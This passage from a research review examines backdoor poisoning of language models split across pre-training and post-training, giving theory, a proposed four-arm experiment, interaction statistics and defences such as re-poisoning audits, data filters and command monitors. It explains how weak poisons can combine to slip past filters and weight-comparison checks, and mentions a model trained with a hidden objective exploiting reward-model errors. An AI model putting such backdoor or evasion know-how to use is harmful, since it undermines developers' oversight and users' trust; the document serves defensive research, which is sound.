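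The digit network was trained to classify patched images of the digits 0 to 4 as 7, and it did so almost every time, with or without clean examples. Adding clean examples made the error spread to patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the attacker had never poisoned. In this case, at least, the poison planted a backdoor by itself, but without clean examples the backdoor worked only on inputs like those in the training data. Someone who poisons web text without knowing how the finished assistant's conversations will look needs the backdoor to work on unfamiliar inputs too.

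### Clean data in the same run or in a later one

Clarke and colleagues did not test whether clean post-training could strengthen a backdoor from pre-training. They mixed the clean and poisoned examples in a single fine-tuning run, so the model could compare them throughout. If the poison comes first and the clean examples much later, the later training might only weaken the link between the trait and the task, without building one between the trait and the trigger. The regression model cannot resolve this question, because it fits all the examples at once and does not account for their order.

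Pre-training poison sits among clean text, but very little of that text would match its task and format. The effect is more plausible in an SFT dataset, since a developer may well combine an outside vendor's examples with many others of the same type. Even for SFT, the evidence comes almost entirely from adapter training on small models. When the team updated all of Gemma's weights, the German answers appeared, but in most runs they had disappeared by the end of training.

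The finding still matters for developers and for experiments on joint poisoning. A developer who checks a supplier's dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone could find no backdoor, then combine it with clean data of the same type and ship a backdoored model. Neither dataset would look dangerous when tested separately, as in the mutual dependence described earlier, but here only one of them contains poison. A comparison of early, late and joint poison could therefore give a misleading result if the conditions also differed in their clean data.

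### Changing what a model reads in pre-training

The remaining evidence comes from language models whose developers deliberately altered the early training data and then applied a known intervention. None of it involves a trigger, but it shows that the content of the early data can change the effect of later steps.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from the pre-training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, far more than models protected by existing post-training methods. However, the filtered models could still use information about biological threats when it appeared in the prompt.

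This also implies that ordinary models are easier to turn to harmful uses because of what their pre-training data contains. In this sense, early content reinforces later training, but the effect concerns knowledge, which takes a lot of text to supply. Most backdoors in this literature require very little new knowledge. For example, a model that can already write German only needs to learn when to switch to it. Earlier poisoning would therefore save an attacker less effort with such a backdoor than with an attack that depends on specialised facts.

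*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found an effect in the opposite direction. Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards, with less damage to the models' other abilities. Their explanation is that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from everything else. Clarke and colleagues also cite this result as an example of how training examples depend on one another.

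If poison behaved in the same way, a larger dose in pre-training could make a developer's clean-up more effective. The comparison is loose, because one of that study's main removal methods adjusts the model's internal activity while it generates text, rather than training it on new data. A developer also knows to look for toxicity, but would not know to look for a particular hidden behaviour. And a clearer internal representation might help an attacker strengthen the behaviour as much as it would help a developer remove it.

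*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), is the closest of these studies to a joint attack. The team wanted a model with a secret aim for other researchers to investigate. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The finished model also exploited errors that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting in the later training.

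Those unrewarded errors partly serve as an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one component to see what it contributes. The second stage did not teach them directly, so the model must have got them from the documents. Showing an interaction would also require evidence that the documents followed by ordinary post-training produce less of the same behaviour. Hu, Wright and colleagues found similar evidence with documents about reward hacking. The effect of these documents largely disappeared after clean training, but the documents then influenced how the models responded to a later task that rewarded cheating.

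In both studies, the researchers wrote the early documents and chose the later training themselves, and they did not need to keep either small or hidden. An outside attacker would have far less control. Still, the pattern suggests a form of joint poisoning that the trigger experiments have not covered, in which early documents describe many behaviours and late examples demonstrate only a few. A reviewer who removed every suspicious example from the post-training data could not tell from those examples alone what else the model had learned to do.

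## Theory: why two poisons might reinforce or cancel each other

There appears to be no theory of a backdoor built from poison in two training stages, but a standard result about reward training explains how two poisons that each fail alone could succeed together. With some further assumptions, the same argument applies to pre-training poison.

### How reward training changes the odds

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the reference model's probability of response y, q(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The PPO objective, reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β, is then

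J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / π(y))

The best solution, stated earlier without proof, is

q*(y) = π(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(q*(y) / π(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into J cancels π and leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the only optimal solution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same solution with a Lagrange multiplier. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

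Suppose that the only possible responses are a harmful answer and a refusal. Dividing the new probability of one by that of the other removes Z:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

The odds are the probability of the harmful answer divided by the probability of the refusal, and the reward gap is the harmful answer's reward minus the refusal's. Reward training therefore multiplies the odds the model already had.

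### An illustration with four models

The numbers here are invented. After clean SFT, a model gives the harmful answer to a triggered prompt at odds of one in a million. After poisoned SFT, it does so 30% of the time. The reward gap divided by β is 5 under a poisoned reward model and −5 under a clean one. Since e^5 is about 148, the poisoned reward model multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by 148, and the clean one divides them by 148.

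| SFT data | Reward model | Harmful answers before reward training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.0001% | Under 0.000001% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 30% | 0.3% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 0.0001% | 0.015% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 30% | 98% |

Sanderson and colleagues found that with PPO, neither poison succeeds alone, but the two together almost always succeed. This result fits the explanation, but they did not report the old odds or the reward gaps, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.

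The two poisons in the table do not interact when their effects are measured in log odds. The SFT poison adds about 13 and the reward poison adds 10, whether or not the other is present. The result looks dramatic in percentages because even a large increase in log odds barely raises a probability that is close to zero. So a "complementary" result does not prove that one poison changed what the model learned from the other. To find out, researchers would have to compare the log probabilities of the responses, because an ASR of 0% or 100% has no finite log odds.

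The outcome depends heavily on the starting odds. If clean SFT had left them at one in a hundred, the same poisoned reward model alone would have led to harmful answers about 60% of the time. This would help explain why Rando and Tramèr, whose clean data contained weaker refusals, say that preference poison works on its own.

The result is just as sensitive to β. Sanderson and colleagues used a β of 0.3 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. With a reward gap of 1.5, the scaled gap is 5 at the PPO setting and 15 at the DPO setting. A scaled gap of 15 raises odds of one in a million to a probability of about 77%. DPO has the same optimum as PPO in theory, so this difference in β could matter a great deal.

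PPO faces a further obstacle because it can reward only the responses that the model samples. Suppose that training includes 6,000 triggered prompts and the model answers each once. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, there is about a 0.6% chance that even one harmful answer appears. PPO would then almost never reach the optimum, at which the model may answer harmfully 77% of the time. A model that starts with a 30% chance of answering harmfully would produce about 1,800 harmful answers to reward. DPO avoids this obstacle because its dataset supplies both the preferred and the rejected responses.

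The obstacle is probably smaller in practice than in the two-response model. Real language models also give vague or half-compliant answers, and a poisoned reward model could reward these first, moving the language model towards full compliance in small steps.

### Extending the argument to pre-training poison

The formula does not depend on where the old odds came from, so pre-training poison, rather than SFT poison, could raise them. Suppose pre-training poison leaves the harmful answer at odds of one in a thousand after clean SFT, instead of one in a million. A developer who tried 250 triggered prompts would have a 78% chance of seeing no harmful answer. With a scaled reward gap of 10, training against a poisoned reward model would then make the model give harmful answers 96% of the time, compared with 2% without the early poison. An early backdoor too weak for the developer to notice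 could therefore determine whether the later attack worked.

This argument applies mainly to preference learning. Poisoned SFT examples contain the harmful answer, so the model does not have to produce it first. Pre-training poison may therefore be less useful to an attacker who poisons SFT data.

One reason the extension could fail is that real training runs stop short of the optimum, so they change the odds less than the formula predicts. This weakens late poison, but it also means clean reward training removes less of an early backdoor.

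Clean data also rarely contains the trigger. The proof treats every prompt separately, so training on prompts without the trigger does not constrain the odds for prompts with it. The fall from 30% to 0.3% in the table assumes that triggered prompts appear in training. Sanderson and colleagues used no triggered prompts in their clean training runs, yet the backdoor still stopped working. The model must have generalized from similar prompts, which the formula does not cover.

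The experiment with two triggers shows the same gap. If one trigger raises the old odds and the other raises the reward for harmful answers, the formula seems to imply a strong effect when a prompt contains both, but there was apparently almost none in the PPO pipeline. No training prompt contained both triggers, so PPO never rewarded a harmful answer to such a prompt.

Finally, training between the two poisons could erase the raised odds. Language models do forget earlier fine-tuning. *Forget About It* (2025) fine-tuned models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on a series of tasks, and they became steadily worse at the first one. But several backdoors have outlasted later training, so it matters which kinds of training cause forgetting.

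### What theories of forgetting imply

The most useful theory treats a trained network as approximately linear in its weights. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel approximation. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and φ(x) a list of how much each weight affects that output. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, use the approximation to study backdoor removal. For a single new training example z with the target output y, their formula reduces to

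change in f(x) = [φ(x)·φ(z) / (φ(z)·φ(z) + λ)] × (y − f(z))

where λ is a constant that limits how far training moves the weights. The fraction measures how much the two inputs overlap, in the sense that the same weights affect both. The last factor is the residual, or how wrong the network currently is about the new example. A clean example weakens a backdoor only if it overlaps with triggered inputs and the network gets it wrong. Ordinary clean fine-tuning often fails the second condition, because a backdoored network already handles clean inputs well.

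Zhu, Tang and colleagues tested the role of the residual on an image classifier with 92% accuracy and an ASR of 99%. They retrained it ten times on 1,000 clean pictures, mislabelling 100 the first time and all 1,000 the last time. As the number of wrong labels rose, both accuracy and ASR fell almost to zero. Their defence uses this method to erase everything a network has learned, then restores its accuracy by training it on correctly labelled pictures.

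This describes more exactly how clean post-training tends to remove behavior that its examples contradict. For a compliance backdoor, refusal examples overlap heavily with triggered requests, and their residual is large if the model has not learned to refuse. For a gibberish backdoor, the residual on clean examples is small.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation to show that later training removes a backdoor completely only if it pushes the weights back along the direction in which the backdoor moved them and leaves the directions used for ordinary work alone. Training at right angles to the backdoor leaves it in place. The paper also repeats the re-poisoning test of Min and colleagues on image models treated with three recent defences, and the ASR returned to above 80% in most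 cases. *BadCLIP++* (2026) similarly relates the effect of a clean training step on image-text models to the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients.

The formula also applies when a second poison is added. Suppose both poisons have the same trigger and target, and λ equals φ(z)·φ(z), so each round of training covers half of the remaining distance to the target. One poison covers 50% of the distance, and two in succession cover 75%, less than the 100% their separate effects add up to. If the model switches to the attacker's response once training has covered 60% of the distance, neither poison works alone, but both together do. Two poisons can therefore reinforce each other in the model's behaviour even though the second covers less distance than the first.

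If the second poison instead pairs the same trigger with a conflicting response, the large overlap makes it undo the first. If the two triggered inputs barely overlap, neither poison affects the other. This analysis assumes that φ stays fixed during training, so it leaves out the possibility that early poison changes how the model represents the trigger. The assumption is especially doubtful over a whole pre-training run.

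In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove that for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order, never reaches the best compromise between the two objectives, however long each stage lasts. The second stage undoes part of the first, and they argue that a KL penalty cannot prevent this. Their proof uses a simplified model with fixed features. It shows that such datasets exist, but not whether a particular backdoor would fade.

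Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further fine-tuning disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one. A fine-tuned model therefore tends to drift back towards its pre-training behaviour. Their theorem could imply that pre-training poison is hard to remove, because the corpus is so large, but it could equally imply that the poison is fragile, because the poison has its own pattern and makes up only a tiny part of that corpus. The proof also ignores the order of the datasets and treats the model as compressing them all at once. The tendency to drift back is more relevant, because if safety training has only suppressed an early backdoor, later fine-tuning on almost anything might partly restore it.

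### Theories of poisoning

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan study how much poison harms a model's general quality. They pre-trained models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It followed an approximate power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, which is surprising. A small shift away from the weights that are best for clean data has no first-order effect on the loss on that data. If the training objective varies smoothly with the poison rate, the damage should therefore grow with the square of that rate.

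To explain the difference, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan solve a regression model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information and a cutoff limits the influence of extreme ones. The exponent relating damage to the amount of poison depends on how much clean data there is for each feature. In one case they solve, it is 0.5 when clean examples are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so doubling the poison raises the damage by 41% when they are scarce and 100% when they are plentiful. When clean examples are scarce, a single poisoned one can dominate a feature. A rare trigger is a little like such a feature, which might help explain why a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, but this is only an analogy because they did not measure backdoor success.

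The part of their theory closest to joint poisoning describes training that continues from an already poisoned checkpoint. The earlier poison contributes a shift in the weights that decays as training goes on, and the new poison contributes one that builds up. To a first approximation the two shifts add, so at that level the theory has no interaction between them. Both shifts belong to a single pre-training run with the same kind of poison, without any SFT or preference learning.

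Another body of theory, on algorithmic collective action, is about groups of people who coordinate changes to their data to steer a learning algorithm. Recent work covers two or more groups, but Sanderson and colleagues point out that these groups all act on one shared dataset at the same time. They suggest that game theory might help model attackers who act at different stages of training.

### How the poisons might reinforce each other

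Besides raising the odds of a response, early poison might teach the model to treat the trigger as distinctive. Late poison would then only have to attach a response to it. This is consistent with the finding by Sivapiromrat and colleagues that similar triggers strengthen one another. If this explanation is right, early poison that pairs a trigger with gibberish should also reduce the number of late examples needed to pair the same trigger with German. The explanation would be wrong, or at least unnecessary, if early poison with an unrelated trigger helped just as much.

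Early documents could also teach the model a rule about the trigger, as the stated-rule poison in the agent experiments may have done, and a few late demonstrations could then lead the model to act on that rule. If so, the finished model should also do things that follow from the rule but that no late example demonstrated. This explanation would be less likely if the model did only what it had seen demonstrated, or if documents that mentioned the trigger and the behaviour without connecting them helped the attack just as much.

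A simpler possibility is that both poisons count towards one threshold. In the credential-stealing experiment of Pallakonda and colleagues, backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. If 600 early examples counted as much as later ones, the attacker would need only about 400 more, and fewer early examples would reduce the number needed later by proportionately less. The explanation would be wrong if adding more early poison did not further reduce that number. In the SFT and DPO results of Sanderson and colleagues, poison from one stage does not replace poison from the other at any fixed rate, but those stages train the model in different ways. The idea is more plausible for pre-training and SFT, since both train the model to predict the attacker's text.

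### How they might interfere

Post-training poison could overwrite a pre-training backdoor if it ties the same trigger to a different response. Suppose the first attacker wanted the trigger to make the model answer in German, and the second wanted French. If the French poison erased the German backdoor, restoring it should take as many new examples as planting it in a model that never had it. If restoring it took far fewer examples, that would mean the French poison had only suppressed it.

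Two intact backdoors can also compete, because the model gives one answer at a time. Suppose a German poison and a French poison would each, on its own, make its language nine times as likely as English, for an ASR of 90%. If both effects survive in full, German and French each appear 47% of the time and English 5%. Each attacker's ASR falls from 90% to 47%, although neither backdoor has weakened. The order of the poisons does not affect this result, so competition alone could not explain a case in which the later language nearly always won, whichever language that was.

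Clean training between the stages might also interfere by narrowing the range of triggers that activate the backdoor. Clean pre-training had this effect on the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues. The early poison would then help a later attacker less if their trigger differed slightly from the original, perhaps because of a change in formatting, than if it matched exactly. With more clean training, the early poison's benefit should shrink faster for the altered trigger than for the exact one. If it shrank equally fast for both, ordinary forgetting would be enough to explain the loss.

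## How to test a combined attack

The competing explanations of how two poisons might work together predict different results, so one set of specially trained models could test most of them. The models can be small, and the poisons can teach a harmless behaviour such as switching from English to German, which is easy to measure and avoids building a dangerous model.

### Four arms

The basic experiment has four arms, a term from clinical trials for groups that receive different treatments.

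| Arm | Pre-training data | Post-training data | What its ASR shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | Clean | Clean | How often the model switches to German anyway |
| Early only | Poisoned | Clean | How much of the early backdoor survives |
| Late only | Clean | Poisoned | What the late poison does alone |
| Both | Poisoned | Poisoned | The joint effect |

For each random seed, researchers pre-train two base models, one on clean text and one on text containing poison. They then make two copies of each base model and give one clean post-training and the other poisoned post-training. This saves money and makes the comparison fairer, because both copies share the same random effects from pre-training. Those effects can be large, judging by how widely the agent backdoors of Hu and colleagues varied between seeds.

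The two base models should start from the same random weights and train on the same clean documents in the same order. In the clean model's data, clean documents of similar length should replace the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues found that extra clean data can complete a backdoor, so the arms of the experiment should not differ in their clean data. The experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* controlled for this well by preparing the clean corpus with the same software as the poisoned ones, with the amount of poison set to zero. The team placed the poison by a fixed rule that others can repeat. Because they inserted only whole sequences, the actual poison rate could differ slightly from the planned one, so researchers should report the actual rate.

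The late poison can go into either the SFT data or the preference data, and each choice needs its own late-only and joint arms. Theory of reward training suggests early poison would help more in preference learning. It would also be useful to run post-training with and without examples that answer German questions in English, as Souly and colleagues did in their test of alignment. If the late poison helps only when those examples are present, it is probably protecting the early backdoor from training that opposes it.

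### Amounts of poison and choice of triggers

The pre-training poison should be fairly weak by itself, with an attack success rate (ASR) of perhaps 1% to 10% after clean post-training, to leave room for a joint effect. A pilot with smaller models could help find a suitable amount, but it would need several seeds because single runs at low poison rates are too noisy to rank.

Four arms test only one pair of amounts. In *Analysis of drug combinations*, a review of how pharmacologists study two drugs together, Foucquier and Guedj (2015) warn that fewer than three dose levels of either drug are unlikely to be enough to demonstrate synergy. Testing more levels of late poison takes relatively little compute because it requires only more post-training. A reasonable plan is to test 0, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 late poisoned examples on every base model, then add more early levels if the first results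 justify the extra pre-training.

Researchers should also vary how closely the late trigger matches the early one, using the same phrase, a phrase that shares a word with it, and an unrelated phrase. If early poison helps just as much with an unrelated phrase, it has probably made the model easier to backdoor in general. These tests require no new pre-training, because only the late data changes. But each late trigger needs its own late-only arm, since some phrases may be easier to learn than others.

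For each stage, a paper should give the number of poisoned examples, the number of tokens in them and the poison rate, and say what the rate is a percentage of. Otherwise, readers can misjudge which attack used more poison, as with Sanderson and colleagues' percentages. The paper should also give the number of passes over the data, which can differ between stages. Hu and colleagues made five passes over their SFT data and three over their preference pairs.

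### What to test, and when

Comparing the finished models shows whether the poisons interact, and testing after every stage helps explain the result. Such tests could show, for instance, that the early backdoor disappeared during SFT and returned during poisoned DPO. A low score in the base model does not mean the early poison failed, because clean SFT can bring out a backdoor that a base model hardly shows.

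Every model, including the clean ones, should get the same set of prompts in four versions: with the trigger, without it, with a harmless substitute in its place, and with a phrase that resembles the trigger. Hu and colleagues used a harmless substitute for their rare trigger. They also put the trigger in two positions, inside a block of context and at a random point in the request. The results were similar. In the largest finished agents, 10.5% and 12.5% of prompts set off the backdoor at least once.

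The number of prompts limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. If none of 250 prompts sets off the backdoor, up to 1.2% of all such prompts might still do so (the 95% upper confidence limit). With 1,000 prompts, that limit falls to 0.3%.

### One result, three measures

Suppose the finished models have ASRs of 0.1% with no poison, 2% with early poison, 5% with late poison and 40% with both. These results seem to show clearly that the two poisons reinforce each other, although one common measure indicates the opposite.

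Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, set out the formulas for four-arm trials with a yes-or-no outcome. Let p₀₀ be the ASR with no poison, p₁₀ with early poison only, p₀₁ with late poison only and p₁₁ with both. The simplest measure compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects:

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 40 − 2 − 5 + 0.1 = 33.1 percentage points

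Another measure supposes that each poison has its own independent chance of setting off the behaviour. Pharmacologists call this Bliss independence. The expected joint ASR is then

p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₁₀ · p₀₁ = 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.001 = 6.9%

The observed 40% is almost six times the ASR expected if the two attacks were independent. At such low rates, the independence prediction is nearly the same as the sum of the separate ASRs, but the prediction and the sum differ at higher rates. If the separate ASRs were 60% and 70%, the sum would be an impossible 130%, while independence would predict 88%.

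The third measure uses log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which reward training adds its effects in theory. The four rates become −6.907, −3.892, −2.944 and −0.405, and the interaction is

−0.405 + 3.892 + 2.944 − 6.907 = −0.476, or about −0.48

The early poison multiplies the odds of a German answer by about 20 and the late poison by about 53. If the two effects multiplied together, the joint ASR would be about 52%, so the observed 40% now counts as mild interference.

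| Measure | Joint ASR expected without interaction | Observed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate effects | 6.9% | 40% | Strong reinforcement |
| Independent action | 6.9% | 40% | Strong reinforcement |
| Log odds | 51.8% | 40% | Mild interference |

All three calculations are correct. Walter and Belo point out that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* similarly states that when two causes affect the same outcome, there is always at least one scale on which the effect of one depends on the other. Researchers who choose the scale after seeing the results can therefore often choose whether to report an interaction.

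Anyone testing a combined attack should state which scale they will use to measure the interaction before training any models. *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)* explains that epidemiologists generally use differences in rates for public health questions, but it argues for a multiplicative model when early risks create a vulnerability that later risks act on. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to know how much worse a combined attack is should compare it with the sum of the separate effects, and a researcher studying how the poisons work should use log odds. Publishing the rates for no poison, each poison alone, and both together lets readers calculate the interaction on either scale.

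Pharmacologists had the same problem with the word "synergy". At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, they agreed to name the model behind the claim by saying "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy" (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015, *What is synergy?*). Papers on poisoning could similarly name the scale, as in "reinforcement on the log-odds scale".

### Fragile interactions

The log-odds result depends heavily on the arm with no poison. If researchers test 1,000 prompts, an ASR of 0.1% in that arm is a single German answer. A second German answer there would change the interaction from −0.48 to +0.22. With none, the interaction would be undefined, which is another reason to compare the log probabilities of the responses directly.

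Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the four rates above are for single attempts and every attempt is independent. With 32 attempts per prompt, they become about 3%, 48%, 81% and 100%. The sum measure then gives an interaction of −25 points instead of +33 for the same models. The main analysis should therefore use single attempts.

### Counting the late examples saved

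A deeper problem with comparing success rates is that the comparison can suggest synergy where there is none. Foucquier and Guedj describe a drug that has a 25% effect at a dose of 4 and a 91% effect at a dose of 8. If someone divides a dose of 8 equally between two tubes and treats them as different drugs, the sum measure predicts a 50% effect and independence predicts about 44%. The actual effect is 91%, so the drug appears to have synergy with itself.

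Poison could easily produce the same illusion. The credential-stealing backdoor of Pallakonda and colleagues usually needed about 1,000 poisoned examples, so two batches of 500 identical examples would fail separately and often succeed together. They would look like complementary attacks, even though the second batch only added more of the same poison.

Measuring the amount of poison needed avoids this problem. Researchers increase the number of poisoned post-training examples until the ASR reaches 50%, in models with and without early poison. If models without early poison need 100 examples and models with it need 30, the early poison has saved the attacker 70 examples. This result is the same whether the ASR is expressed as a percentage or in log odds, because 50% is the same point on both scales. It also shows whether early poison would be worth an attacker's effort.

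To find out whether the early poison does more than replace some of the late poison, researchers can use an index based on Loewe additivity, the other model in the Saariselkä agreement:

index = e / E + l / L

Here e and l are the amounts of early and late poison that together reach 50%, and E and L are the amounts that each would need alone. Suppose 10,000 early documents or 100 late examples would be enough alone. If 2,500 early documents and 30 late examples are enough together, the index is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. An index below 1 means reinforcement. If the attacker still needed 75 late examples with the 2,500 early documents, the index would be 1, meaning the two poisons add up without reinforcing each other. If no amount of early poison reaches 50% alone, the first term drops out, and any fall in the number of late examples needed counts as reinforcement.

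Finding E, however, requires pre-training with several amounts of poison. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* also cautions that neither Bliss nor Loewe is right for every pair of drugs, since each assumes something about how the drugs act. Loewe seems suitable when both poisons teach the model the same response to the same trigger, but less clearly so when one teaches the response and the other corrupts the reward model. The number of late examples saved is useful in either case, so it should be the second measure in any joint experiment.

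Pallakonda and colleagues found that, close to the threshold, chance in training can decide whether a backdoor forms at all. An average success rate of 50% could therefore mean that the backdoor works half the time in every model, or that it works every time in half the models and never in the rest. Researchers should report individual runs as well as the average.

### What the experiment would cost

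A common rule estimates the computation for training a language model as six operations for each parameter and each token. A model with 4 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

At this size, Hu and colleagues used about 1,730 H200 GPU-hours for pre-training and about 100 for full post-training. These figures give the following estimates for three seeds.

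| Part of the experiment | Training runs | H200 processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, clean and poisoned | 6 | about 10,400 |
| Post-training for the four arms | 12 | about 1,200 |
| Four more amounts of late poison | 24 | about 2,400 |
| Related and unrelated triggers, at one late amount | 12 | about 1,200 |
| Each further amount of early poison, pre-training only | 3 | about 5,200 |

At an assumed rental price of three dollars an hour per processor, the four arms would cost about 35,000 dollars. This estimate excludes failed runs, pilots, writing the poison and testing the models. If Hu and colleagues shared their base models, another team would need to pre-train only two more clean models, but it would have to use the existing triggers and amounts of poison.

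Three seeds may be too few to detect an interaction. Suppose each arm has n independent runs and the ASR has a variance of s² between runs. The sum measure combines four averages, each with a variance of s²/n, so its variance is 4s²/n. The average effect of late poison, taken over models with and without early poison, has a variance of s²/n. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size. Walter and Belo note that clinical trials of this type are often too small to detect interactions.

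With three seeds and a typical variation of 10 points between runs, the interaction would have a standard error of about 12 points. An experiment of this size could detect an interaction of 33 points but not one of 10. Branching from shared base models should reduce the error somewhat. More test prompts cannot replace more seeds, because all the prompts test the same trained model.

### Cheaper substitutes

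Researchers could avoid some or all of the pre-training, but every shortcut changes the early poison in a way that could affect the answer.

| Substitute | Cost compared with pre-training a 4B model | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the pre-training of an open 4B model for 5 billion tokens | About 5% | The long clean training after the poison, and control over the earlier data |
| Fine-tuning a base model on synthetic documents | Well under 1% | The surrounding web text, and the effect of spreading poison thinly |
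| Using poisoned models that others have released | No pre-training | The choice of trigger, behaviour and amount of poison |
| Pre-training a model with 0.6 billion parameters | About a quarter, on Hu and colleagues' figures | Behaviours that small models cannot learn |

Continued pre-training is the best compromise for most purposes, because the model still learns from ordinary text mixed with poison. But it probably makes the early poison look more durable than it would be in a full pre-training run, since much less clean text follows. When the poison arrives may also matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* tested gibberish and French text in models similar to OLMo, and found that the relation between the amount of poison and the damage changed during training. Although the paper measured damage to general quality, this finding is a reason to start from several checkpoints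 instead of only the last.

Synthetic documents are useful for comparing what different early texts teach, such as a stated rule and a demonstration. They are much less useful for testing whether poison persists through later training. If researchers train a finished chatbot on them, the poison meant to come early comes after the original safety training, which reverses the order they want to study.

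Of the models that Zhang, Rando and colleagues plan to release, those from the jailbreak attack would be the most useful. That attack failed, so adding poison during post-training could still produce a large measurable effect.

Experiments that replace full pre-training with a substitute that takes less compute could also help researchers choose the poison amounts and triggers for the full experiment. If the substitute's results agree with those of full pre-training on one set of four arms, researchers have more reason to trust the substitute on other sets.

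### Re-poisoning as an audit

If a model's attack success rate is near zero after clean post-training, its developer could look for a dormant backdoor with the re-poisoning test that Min and colleagues used on image classifiers. They mixed the poison with clean examples to preserve ordinary accuracy, and a test on a language model would need the same precaution.

The suspect model should be compared with a control that has never had the backdoor but has otherwise gone through the same training, including any defence. Both models are then trained on increasing numbers of poisoned examples (1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on) until each reaches an ASR of 50%. If the suspect model needs 5 examples and the control needs 50, some effect of the old poison probably remains. If both need 50, there is no sign of a dormant backdoor.

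Repeating the test with an unrelated trigger would also help distinguish one particular dormant backdoor from a general vulnerability, in which the model learns every new backdoor quickly.

The test is straightforward in the four-arm experiment, where researchers know the trigger and have clean models. Outside developers usually have neither. They could list suspicious phrases from their data and compare each with many random phrases of similar length and rarity in the same model. If the model learned to respond to a suspicious phrase far faster than to the random ones, that phrase would deserve investigation. This method would miss any trigger not on the list, and a phrase's ordinary meaning could make it easier to learn even without poisoning.

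### Testing defences against both poisons

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes defences that remove suspicious data before training, defences that limit the effect of poison during training, and defences that examine or repair a finished model. Developers of agents can also check an agent's actions while it runs. Researchers should test each defence on all four arms, because a defence that stops either poison alone may fail when both are present.

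To test clean alignment, researchers can vary the amount of clean preference or safety training and record how much each arm needs before its ASR falls below a threshold such as 1%. If the joint arm needs far more than the single-attack arms, a developer who tested only single attacks would stop the clean training too early. Models that fall below the threshold should then go through the re-poisoning test, since alignment may only have made the backdoor dormant.

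Data filters need a similar comparison. Suppose an attacker adds 120 poisoned examples to the post-training data and a filter removes 90% of them, leaving 12. Those 12 are too few if a backdoor takes 100 examples, as it normally would, but enough if poison in the pre-training data has reduced the requirement to 10. Researchers therefore can't judge a filter only by the share of poison it catches. They also have to train both clean and poisoned base models on the filtered data.

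Pallakonda and colleagues tested several ways to detect a backdoor in a finished agent. In one test, they raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, and looked for the attacker's command in the responses to ordinary prompts. At the highest setting, backdoored agents produced it on 2% to 4% of prompts, while agents trained only on clean examples never did in 12,000 attempts. The researchers could not distinguish backdoored agents from clean ones using alignment benchmarks.

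They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. The poisoned agents' weights had moved 2.2 times as far as a clean reference's at one model size and 1.5 times as far at the other. This method could fail against a joint attack. The developer would train the clean reference from the same base model, so the reference would contain the same early poison and the comparison would reveal only the late poison. Half the fine-tuning data in these experiments was poison. If early poison let an attacker use much less late poison, the difference in movement might be too small to notice.

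Monitoring actions does not depend on how the backdoor got into the model, so joint poisoning should matter less here. In the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend, a small classifier screens every command and refers the most suspicious to a language model, which judges whether the conversation justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious command, but those commands were all identical. It wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands and added about half a second per command on average. A harder test would use the agent backdoor that downloads and runs a script in response to a set-up request, because such a command may look like a reasonable way to do the job. A command monitor also cannot help against a backdoor that makes a chatbot switch language or comply with a harmful request.

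### Existing benchmarks and the cost objection

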